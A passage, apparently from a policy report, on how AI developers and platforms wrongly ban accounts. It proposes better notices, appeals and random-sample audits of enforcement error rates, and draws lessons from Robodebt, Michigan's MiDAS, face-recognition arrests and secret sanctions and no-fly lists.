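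In other cases, users could not find out what accusation they had to answer. *Toronto woman says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of memories and could reach only chatbots. SmarterArticles, citing CBC News, says Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never named the rule. Ault suspects a hacker, but nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand, waited nine months to learn that the problem was her toddler running around on a beach.

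Some appeals in effect require access to the account the company has just closed. Public comments to the Oversight Board describe people who opened new accounts to pay for Meta's support service, and then lost those too for evading a ban. Stan McDowall, a wedding photographer in New Zealand, could not log in to stop his advertisements, and says Meta charged him more than NZ$1,300 for them while he was locked out.

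Journalists choose striking cases, so these don't show how often Meta gets bans wrong. But in some of them, Meta missed a mistake on appeal and then found it easily once a reporter asked. The threatened journalist had similarly needed friends at the company.

New Zealand tried to give small businesses a better way to complain by setting up a government inbox. Officials forwarded 457 matters from about 192 people and businesses, but don't know how many accounts were restored because Meta, citing privacy, would not discuss individual cases.

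Meta defends its automation by saying it is improving. A spokesman told the New York Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had issued the five bans the newspaper asked about. No outsider has checked the 13% figure. Even if it is right, a lower error rate doesn't help someone who is wrongly banned and whose appeal can't correct the mistake.

On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity, its coding tool. Millions of people saw the post, a Google DeepMind employee promised to fix the problem, and the account was back within a day. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed the systems it uses to detect hijacked accounts, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026).

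Google promised to let more people recover suspended accounts by text message. It also said that when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, its standard practice is to warn them and then disable only that service. Both are sensible. A text message can show that the owner still has the phone, which helps when Google suspects a thief, but the owner can't use it to contest an accusation of misconduct. Text-message recovery would not have helped the San Francisco father who lost his email and phone service along with his Google account.

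Confining a ban to one service would limit that kind of damage. Another developer complained that a freeze on his Google payments had spread to his advertising income and YouTube channel, so a single doubtful transaction may still have wide effects.

### When notice can wait

Some people should not get full notice immediately. If a woman reports that her former boyfriend is using a chatbot to plan an attack on her, a notice to him that mentions her complaint could put her in more danger. Police may also need a few days before a suspect learns of an investigation.

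Delaying notice keeps a measure secret only if the account holder can't detect it, and anyone whose account is closed will know that something has happened. A company that wants to delay notice should therefore monitor or filter the account rather than ban it. A second person should approve the delay in writing for a fixed period, such as seven days. When that period ends, the notice should go out automatically unless someone approves an extension for new reasons.

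The identity of a complainant is a better thing to withhold permanently. Article 17 allows a service to reveal it only where strictly necessary.

Companies also worry that giving reasons will help offenders avoid detection. An extortionist with forty accounts could compare forty detailed notices and work out where the threshold is. A company can leave the score and the threshold out of the notice and still tell the user what they did. In Pike's case, it could list all 46 messages at issue without revealing which raised the flag. A vaguer notice would harm her more than a criminal, who already knows what he was doing, because she may not realise which part of an ordinary job looked like a crime.

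If giving the user even a summary would be dangerous, an independent advocate with access to the whole file could argue the user's side, as in some courts that hear secret evidence. This is a weak substitute for disclosure, because the advocate usually can't ask the accused about the details that matter most. Companies should rarely need such advocates. The problem is much harder for governments that put people on secret lists.

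When an account has been stolen, the notice should also go to the email address the company held before the suspicious login, because the thief may have changed the address on the account.

### An appeal that Pike could use

Suppose the developer had gone on to ban Pike. A workable notice could read:

> We closed your account on 16 October under our malware rule, which covers self-spreading code. Between 12 and 14 October you asked the model to rebuild the part of a ransomware program that spreads between machines. The messages are attached. Software flagged the activity, an analyst proposed the ban and a senior reviewer approved it. The rule exempts work that a client has authorised. If this applies to you, you can reply to this email within six months and attach any evidence. You do not need your account to reply. We will answer within seven days.

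Belo's notice named no rule, so the company had almost nothing to answer. Pike can answer this notice with the hospital's letter. Tick boxes for common explanations, such as authorised security work or fiction, would help people who don't write well, but they should still have room to explain in their own words.

A criminal could send a forged letter, so the reviewer should call the hospital on a number from its public website and disclose only what is needed to confirm the job.

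The reviewer must be new to the case, able to reverse the ban, and free to look at evidence beyond the flagged messages. Meta's complaint about the burden is somewhat understandable given its scale, but by the earlier estimate, 74 people could review all of Anthropic's appeals for half a year. If the ban stands, the reply should address Pike's explanation. If she has a paid account, she should then be able to go to an outside body like those under Article 21.

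Deadlines should reflect how quickly each measure does harm. The periods below are suggestions.

| Measure | Answer due | If the developer misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Before it expires | Access returns, with the risky kind of request still blocked |
| Suspension of an organisation | 1 day | The same |
| Suspension of one person | 2 days | The same |
| Ban on a paid or long-used account | 7 days | The same until someone decides, unless the ban was for threatening a person |
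| Ban on a new, unpaid account | 30 days | The ban stays until someone decides |

The last row is stricter because a spammer could otherwise file thousands of appeals and get his accounts back when the reviewers fell behind.

Pike needs her notes and her firm's files while the appeal is open, because the hospital's deadline is fixed. The developer should let her download them through a separate page, stop charging her, and delete nothing. It can withhold the rebuilt malware until the reviewer decides. Illegal images must always stay locked, but a father accused over one photograph can still have his other family photos.

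If Pike wins, restoring her login is only part of the repair. The developer should also:

- refund the days she lost and restore her subscription and saved work;
- lift any bans on colleagues or other accounts that followed from hers;
- keep the mistaken flags out of any later case against her;
- correct anything it told her employer, the police or another company;
- send her a plain statement that she broke no rule, which she can show to clients;
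- look for other people whom the same fault affected, without waiting for them to appeal.

Notice, reasons and an appeal do not compensate a user for a lost contract. The terms of service will limit what most users can claim, although Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets them seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. A developer could offer modest fixed compensation for each day of a wrongful ban on a paid account, which would also give it a financial reason to answer appeals quickly.

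## Audits that measure how often enforcement is wrong

An appeal can correct a mistake only for the person who files it. A company has to check cases that nobody complained about to find out how many other people it has wrongly punished. Companies more often publish counts of appeals, which are easy to misread.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic has published counts of bans, appeals and reversals for each half-year since July 2024. The last three columns are calculated from those counts. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end in a reversal.

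| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

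Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Banned users appealed about as often as before, and their appeals were three times as likely to succeed. The counts don't show whether a larger share of the bans were wrong or the people deciding appeals became more careful or more lenient.

Anthropic gives no reason for the rise in bans. ITHome's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), a Chinese article about the figures, notes that the company has not published a full breakdown of the grounds for the bans. The article's suggested causes are guesses.

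A change in what Anthropic counts doesn't explain the jump, because the grounds for a ban were the same in the periods just before and after it. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic named only breaches of its usage policy as grounds. Its next report added breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, which makes the first two periods hard to compare with the later ones.

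Other known enforcement campaigns were too small or too late. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. That is about 0.2% of the 11.4 million. *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, in the Russian trade publication Sostav, reports that Anthropic also tightened its checks on users in August and September, but the half-year was over by then.

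Customers whom Anthropic later found in breach of its rules provided 5–7% of its revenue from January to September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). The revenue share doesn't show how many accounts were involved or how many of those findings were right.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

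In the first half of 2026, the share of Anthropic's bans that were wrongful depends mostly on the 11 million that nobody appealed. If all of those were right, the only wrongful bans were the 42,000 that Anthropic reversed, about 0.4% of the total. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 10.6% of all bans, or 1.2 million, were wrongful.

Both figures assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, that it had decided all of them by the end of June, and that each appeal concerned a separate ban made in the same six months. If its reviewers recognised only half of the mistaken bans that people appealed, both figures would double, to about 0.7% and 21%.

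The 10.6% is also not a maximum, because innocent people may be less likely to appeal than violators. ITHome relays unconfirmed complaints from a developer whose appeal page had no form, only a message that the account would stay closed, and from someone who lost an account 15 minutes after opening it and so had little reason to appeal. But a spammer who opened a thousand accounts with a script also has little reason to appeal. If such accounts make up most of the bans, the true share is probably far below 10.6%.

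It is also unclear what counts as one reversal. When Anthropic restored the accounts of Belo, a money-transfer company, it may have counted one reversal for the company or more than 60, one for each account.

An overturn rate is also a poor target for managers. A company can reduce it to zero by rejecting every appeal within minutes, and the rate will rise if the company starts reading appeals properly.

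### Re-judging a random sample

A better method is to select bans at random and have people judge them again without knowing the outcome. Random selection matters because companies tend to publicise their best cases. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical.

The auditor starts from a complete list of bans, which independent records can help to verify, and uses a computer to select the cases for review. Reviewers who haven't seen the cases before get the evidence without the classifier's score or the first reviewer's notes. These cases are mixed with files on accounts that the company took no action against. Two reviewers judge each file separately, and a third settles disagreements.

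In a case like Joanna Pike's, the new reviewers could easily repeat the first mistake, because the hospital's letter might still be missing from the file. So for at least part of the sample, the auditor should write to the account holders and ask for an explanation. Many people won't reply, and not replying doesn't prove guilt. If an auditor finds 9 of 300 bans clearly wrong and 231 clearly right, and can't resolve the other 60, the auditor should report an error rate between 3% and 23%. Telephoning a few of the 60, chosen at random, would narrow that range.

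The reviewers also make mistakes, and an auditor can correct for this after testing them on planted cases. Let s be the share of wrongful bans that they recognise as wrong, and f the share of correct bans that they mistakenly call wrong. If e is the true error rate, the rate they report will be

reported rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

which rearranges into

e = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewers call 6% of bans wrong, and in tests with planted cases they call 60% of wrongful bans and 2% of correct bans wrong. The true error rate is then about 0.04/0.58, or 6.9%. This estimate is valid only if the planted cases are about as difficult as the real ones.

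### How many cases are enough

If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an e of roughly 3/n when e is small. For example, if the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time.

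The table applies the rule to Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, assuming an hour of work on each case.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Wrongful bans could still number | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.14 million | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 114,000 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 11,400 | 3,000 |

Even the audit in the last row would take far less time than the 1.9 million hours needed to review every ban for ten minutes. Precision depends on the size of the sample and barely on the number of bans, so a service with a tenth as many bans would need to check about as many cases for the same precision. Audits are therefore a greater burden for small companies, relative to their size.

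Even if a sample contains no errors, there could therefore be more than a hundred thousand mistaken bans, and a company that announces "no errors in 300 cases" should also report that number. If the auditor finds 12 errors in 300 cases, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%, or between about 260,000 and 780,000 mistaken bans.

### Which cases to include

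A simple random sample will consist largely of the most common kind of ban. If 2% of bans hit paid or long-used accounts, as assumed earlier, a sample of 300 will include only about six of them. The auditor should instead use a stratified sample, dividing the bans into groups and drawing separately from each.

Suppose that 0.5% of bans on new, unpaid accounts are wrong, and 12% of the 228,000 bans on paid or long-used accounts are wrong. The first group would then contain about 56,000 wrongful bans and the second about 27,000. The overall error rate would be only 0.7%, and a company that published just that figure would hide the 12% error rate among the people who have most to lose.

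An auditor can also divide cases by type of action. Police referrals are few enough to check every one. The auditor should draw separate samples for suspensions of whole organisations and for bans that accuse someone of child abuse.

Error rates can also vary by language and nationality. In October 2026 Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but it has not confirmed that nationality caused these suspensions. Published totals can't show whether suspensions after identity checks are wrong more often for Russian passport holders than for others. An auditor could find out by comparing the two groups among people who live in supported countries.

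Sometimes the group is a profession, such as malware analysts. An auditor could find analysts like Pike through the email domains of security firms and check whether the malware rule fails for them far more often than for everyone else.

The audit should also cover accounts that the company did not act against, because otherwise a company could get a good result by banning almost nobody. A random sample would probably miss serious violators. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to one, 300 random accounts have only a 3% chance of including any. It makes more sense to sample accounts just below the threshold, flags that staff dismissed, and people whom victims reported. For referrals, the sample should include cases that staff considered sending to the police but didn't, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which OpenAI considered referring in June 2025.

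This part of an audit intrudes on privacy, since reviewers will read the conversations of people whom nobody has accused of anything. Removing names and keeping the sample small reduce the harm but don't eliminate it.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must also send each statement of reasons to a public database.

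*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first reports in a new standard format, which cover the second half of 2025. It compares the reports of eight large platforms with 630 million database entries from the same six months. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the automated system catches. The last two columns both count actions the platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, so they should be about equal.

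| Platform | Precision | Recall | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96.0% | 52.0% | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 97.0% | 73.0% | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 98.0% | 87.0% | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 96.0% | 93.0% | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
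| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | None | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Precision is the most useful of these figures for assessing wrongful enforcement. Even a precision of 96%, if it held for all the actions in Facebook's report, would mean nearly 7 million wrong actions in six months.

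The platforms calculated these figures themselves, and the results depend heavily on how they decided which actions were right. A company might count an action as correct if nobody overturned it. By that method, Anthropic's precision for the first half of 2026 would be 99.6%, which only restates the optimistic 0.4% error rate.

Platforms also report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, but this can be nearly meaningless when violations are rare. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% alongside its recall of 0.15%. Both figures can be true if about 1.1% of the items were violations. In a million such items, the system would catch 16 of roughly 10,800 violations and still be 98.9% accurate, because it correctly ignores almost everything else. YouTube's recall for advertisements was 99.96%, so the 0.15% recall for users' content may reflect a different definition or a mistake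 in the report.

Few platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave only overall figures. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. The breakdown matters because overall precision can be 96% even when precision is only 50% in a language that accounts for 2% of actions.

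X's database entries cover only illegal content, nearly all of it labelled as synthetic media. X claimed to have handled practically every item without automation on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X also took a median of 31 days to submit an entry. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X scored worst of the eight platforms for its database entries and joint best for its report, which suggests that separate teams prepare the two.

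Even with better data entry, the database could not be used to audit wrongful bans. For good privacy reasons, its entries can't be traced to a particular user or post, so nobody outside the company can re-judge a decision. Account bans are also hard to pick out. More than three-quarters of Meta's entries have the content type "other", with "accounts" as a label. The database can still expose inconsistent reports, as it did for LinkedIn and YouTube.

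### What AI developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports under the Act, each with a short overview and separate data files. Neither overview contains an error rate.

OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the directory of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. If OpenAI removes a post and closes the account behind it, it reports two actions for one piece of content. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access. OpenAI warns that the data may not be comparable between services or between years.

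Anthropic's report covers May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The global series of bans and appeals covers more but isn't broken down by rule, language or detection method. A breakdown by rule alone would show whether the 42,000 reversals came from one faulty rule or from many.

### Who should carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Main weakness |
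|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit team | Complete, and immediate | Low | Its managers may have approved the rule it is testing |
| An outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract or the law provides | Moderate | The company pays it and may choose not to hire it again |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | High, at least from the company | Few staff, slow procedures, and a government reading private conversations |

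The Digital Services Act uses the second type. Under Article 37, services that the European Commission has designated as very large must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. A firm can't audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, or sell related services to the company in the year before or after an audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't.

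These are sensible protections, but the audit tests whether the company complied with the Act, and a company can comply while its bans are often wrong. Article 37 does not specifically require the auditor to estimate what share of bans are wrongful. For ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine, the first audit may not cover account bans.

The three types work best together. An internal team could test each rule every month, because it can start at once and knows how the classifiers work. The team should report to the board rather than the head of enforcement. Once a year, an outside firm could draw its own sample and publish the result. A regulator could then re-judge perhaps 60 of the firm's 300 cases, with names removed. This would make a lenient auditor easier to spot without requiring a large staff.

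Companies have an understandable reason to resist these audits. A company that reports a 5% error rate will look worse than a competitor that has never checked, and its report may help people sue it. Audits will therefore probably remain rare or secret unless the law requires the same audit from every large developer.

### What should follow a bad result

Before an audit starts, a company should decide what error rate would count as a bad result. A natural limit follows from how sure it must be before banning someone. If it must be at least 90% sure, no more than 10% of its bans should be wrong. Anthropic would exceed even this lenient limit if its unappealed bans were wrong as often as its appealed ones.

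Suppose an audit of the malware rule finds that 36 of 300 bans (12%) were wrongful, and that 20 of the 36 people wrongly banned work in security. That day, the company should stop using the rule to support bans, though it can still use the rule to flag accounts and block individual requests.

Next, staff should look for everyone else whose account was wrongly closed. If the rule has closed 5,000 accounts, about 600 probably belonged to people who broke no rule, and the audit has identified only 36. Reviewing all 5,000 at ten minutes each would take about 830 hours, or a little over two weeks for ten people. Staff should begin with accounts at security firms, where the sample suggests mistakes are concentrated. People like Pike should then get the same repairs as someone who won an appeal.

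The company should publish the error rate with its range, how it drew the sample, how many accounts it restored, and what it changed.

Before the rule can support bans again, it should pass a test on a fresh sample. A rule rewritten to fix 36 known mistakes will handle those cases well, so repeating the test on the old sample would prove very little.

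## What state penalties and watchlists show

Outsiders can rarely find out why a company's ban went wrong, but courts and public inquiries have examined several government systems in detail, often with the power to demand internal documents. Many of the faults they found could also occur when companies enforce their rules.

### Robodebt's averaged fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for their annual pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that software spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, the department demanded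 repayment.

Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and correctly reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights he then spends on benefits. His annual pay of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software calculates that he failed to report A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, he appears to owe A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, when he actually owes nothing. The error comes from the averaging, because every figure that went into the calculation is accurate.

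Averaging works for someone with steady pay but not for people who move in and out of work, and they are the ones likely to claim benefits for part of a year. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it divided all the suspicious requests from a firm's account by the number of staff and treated every employee as a minor offender.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the official inquiry's verdict that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

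People had to disprove debts from as long as five years earlier, when nobody had told them to keep their payslips. The Robodebt inquiry called this unreasonable in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry also criticised the software because it could not depart from its fixed rules.

Before the scheme began, officials could have compared 300 averaged debts with people's real payslips and seen how often the method counted income those people had not earned. Any company could test a new ban rule the same way, and it would take a few weeks of staff time.

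But a test helps only if someone acts on the result, and the department already had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. After public criticism, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The scheme continued for more than two years after that, until the government's senior lawyer advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law.

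The National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It thought there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute. The audit probably made things worse, because the department could cite it against its critics.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, a stronger power to obtain information, and a log of what a department tells the investigators. It also wanted the government to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and to consider creating a body to audit those decisions. A company can't give its auditor legal powers, but it can give the auditor direct access to its files and to staff who raised concerns. It will be more reluctant to hand over legal advice, because the advice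 might later help someone sue it.

Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Companies seem to face the same problem, since an appeal form won't help much if managers have promised investors a particular saving from automation.

### MiDAS and the meaning of silence

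Michigan's unemployment agency also treated an average as evidence and used it to accuse people of fraud. Its MiDAS software compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, MiDAS spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Anyone who had drawn benefits in one of those weeks then appeared to have committed fraud.

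MiDAS sent these people a questionnaire, in some cases years after their benefits had ended. Many never saw it, because the agency sent it to an online account they no longer used or to an old mailing address. They had 10 or 14 days to answer, and if they missed the deadline, the agency concluded that they had lied.

An honest answer could be just as damaging. The form asked why the person had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered "I needed the money" as an option. Choosing it led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person had denied lying in the previous question. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

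Silence proves very little when notices don't reach people. If 70% of cheats ignore the questionnaire and 50% of innocent people never see it, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises a 50% probability of fraud only to 58%. A company could easily avoid reading too much into silence by checking that a notice arrived, trying a second address, and never counting a missed deadline as an admission.

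Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the ones that nobody had appealed. The first two rows below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last row and column are calculated from them.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed, roughly |
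|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 93% error rate that people often quote for MiDAS dates from when the state had reviewed only 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017), so the completed review is the better source.

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the person was entitled to the money, only that the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people who had not meant to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals so far that year to averaged wages. Reviewers dropped those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures,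 so some may have involved real overpayments that nobody could prove.

These figures are relevant to the 11 million Anthropic bans that nobody appealed. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7%, and a review of the rest reversed 70%. Judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of all the appeals they heard in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers other kinds of decision and a later period, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Still, it would be unwise to assume that people who don't appeal are mostly guilty.

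The table also gives some support to human review, since findings that went to an investigator were wrong about half as often. But the investigators may have received different cases, and they were still wrong 44% of the time, which is a terrible error rate for findings of fraud. Staff could follow the same decision trees as the software, so a person's involvement didn't necessarily mean that anyone had thought about the case. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants. That reluctance may have been the agency's best safeguard, but it was part of the reason a contractor had recommended automation.

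The state's figures differ on how many findings involved a person. In court, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of all its fraud findings were potentially automatic, but its review classed 64% of the cases as resolved by computer. MiDAS recorded a staff member's name beside each stage that person had moved forward, even if they had only clicked a screen to confirm that no questionnaire had come back. The record proposed for Pike's case avoids this ambiguity by including what the approver saw.

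### Arrests after a face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two small daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photo of him. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, spent about 30 hours in custody.

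Face-recognition software searches a large collection of photos for the faces that most resemble a person in a video. In a collection of ten million, about ten people will have even a one-in-a-million likeness to him, and the culprit may not be among them. Because the software selected the suspect for his resemblance, a witness who then picks him out is largely confirming that resemblance, much as a second classifier repeats the first one's mistake.

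Under Williams's June 2024 settlement with the city, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The city also paid $300,000 and agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

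Other police forces have kept making the mistake. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, after a face search and a line-up in which the victim identified him as the man who had exposed himself to her. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and that his phone's location data put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case months later. The department says it never arrests anyone solely on a face match. That was narrowly true here, since officers also had the victim's identification, but Detroit's rule would have barred the line-up without evidence beyond the face match.

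Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, according to local news reports from March 2026. Police in Fargo had used face recognition on images of the suspect. Lipps's bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and a call to her bank in July could have prevented her arrest and detention. The case ended soon after her lawyer produced the records, and she was released on Christmas Eve after almost six months.

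Robert Williams and Lipps were both arrested on warrants, so approval by a judge did not protect them. A judge who receives only the match and a confident summary has little chance of spotting a mistaken match. A warrant application should therefore disclose that a face search produced the name and list the checks that officers have not made.

Police have a reasonable case for using face recognition software. It can produce a name when there is no other lead, and detectives can then look for evidence. The EU's AI Act already forbids police to rely on some biometric matches alone. The British government began consulting in December 2025 on a specific law for police face recognition.

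Companies can adopt Detroit's rule more easily than the police can, because they usually have more kinds of evidence. If a developer links Joanna Pike's account to a banned user because both used the same office network, it shouldn't count their matching time zones as further proof, since people in the same office share a time zone. A separate payment record or a reply from her employer would be independent evidence.

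### Secret lists

In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The EU then froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and he had no court to turn to, because the EU argued that it was only carrying out the UN's decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in September 2008. It held that European courts must review such measures even when they implement a UN decision, and that the measures against Kadi had violated his rights to be heard and to judicial review. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply, and listed him again.

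In July 2013 the Court ruled for Kadi a second time. It said the authorities must show that at least one of their reasons is well founded, and the listed person doesn't have to prove them wrong. Where secrecy is justified, a court can look at the evidence in private, or the authorities can give the person a summary. If the authorities produce nothing, the court must decide from the material it has. The Court found one of the reasons against Kadi too vague and no evidence to support the rest.

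The UN had already removed him from its al-Qaeda list in October 2012. In response to cases like his, the Security Council had created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests to leave the list. The Ombudsperson spends some months collecting information from governments, talks to the person, and writes a report for the Council's sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. Most completed requests have ended in removal.

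This design is clever because the list's managers have to act to keep someone on it. But governments can withhold secret evidence from the Ombudsperson, who has no role in most of the UN's other sanctions lists. A company could copy that rule at modest cost. An outside reviewer would read the whole file, and a recommendation to lift a ban would take effect after a week unless a named executive rejected it in writing.

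The United States was even more secretive about its No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft. Travellers who complained used to receive a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. In Latif v. Holder, 13 American citizens and residents challenged this procedure. In June 2014, a federal judge in Oregon applied the three-factor test from Mathews v. Eldridge and ruled it unconstitutional.

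The US government now tells Americans who have been refused boarding whether they are on the No Fly List and, if they ask, gives whatever unclassified reasons it can. A federal appeals court accepted this revised procedure in 2019, even though it lets the government leave out important evidence. The government has a serious argument for withholding evidence, since a bomb on an aircraft could kill hundreds of people and an informant could be murdered if the reasons identified him. An AI developer will very rarely be in that position, because its evidence is usually the user's own messages, which the user has already seen.

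Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security involved the most ordinary mistake, a form filled in incorrectly. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University who was in a wheelchair recovering from surgery. They held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her there two months earlier by ticking the lists she should be on, when the form's instructions were to tick the lists she should *not* be on.

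The agent discovered this at a deposition in 2013. Officials had taken her off the No Fly List soon after her arrest, but related entries had spread to other government databases. The State Department had revoked her visa, so she had to finish her doctorate abroad. The government fought her case for years and relied on secrecy, but eventually conceded that she was no threat. In January 2014 a judge ordered it to trace the mistake through its databases and correct every copy.

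A confirmation screen would probably have saved her nine years. It could have displayed "You are about to stop this person from boarding any flight" before the agent submitted the form. A second approver might also have asked why the supporting file contained no reason for such a severe measure. A company could add both safeguards to its ban software in a week. Correcting every copy of a record is harder, because the company must have kept a list of recipients, as recommended earlier for police referrals.

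### Immigration enforcement in 2025 and 2026

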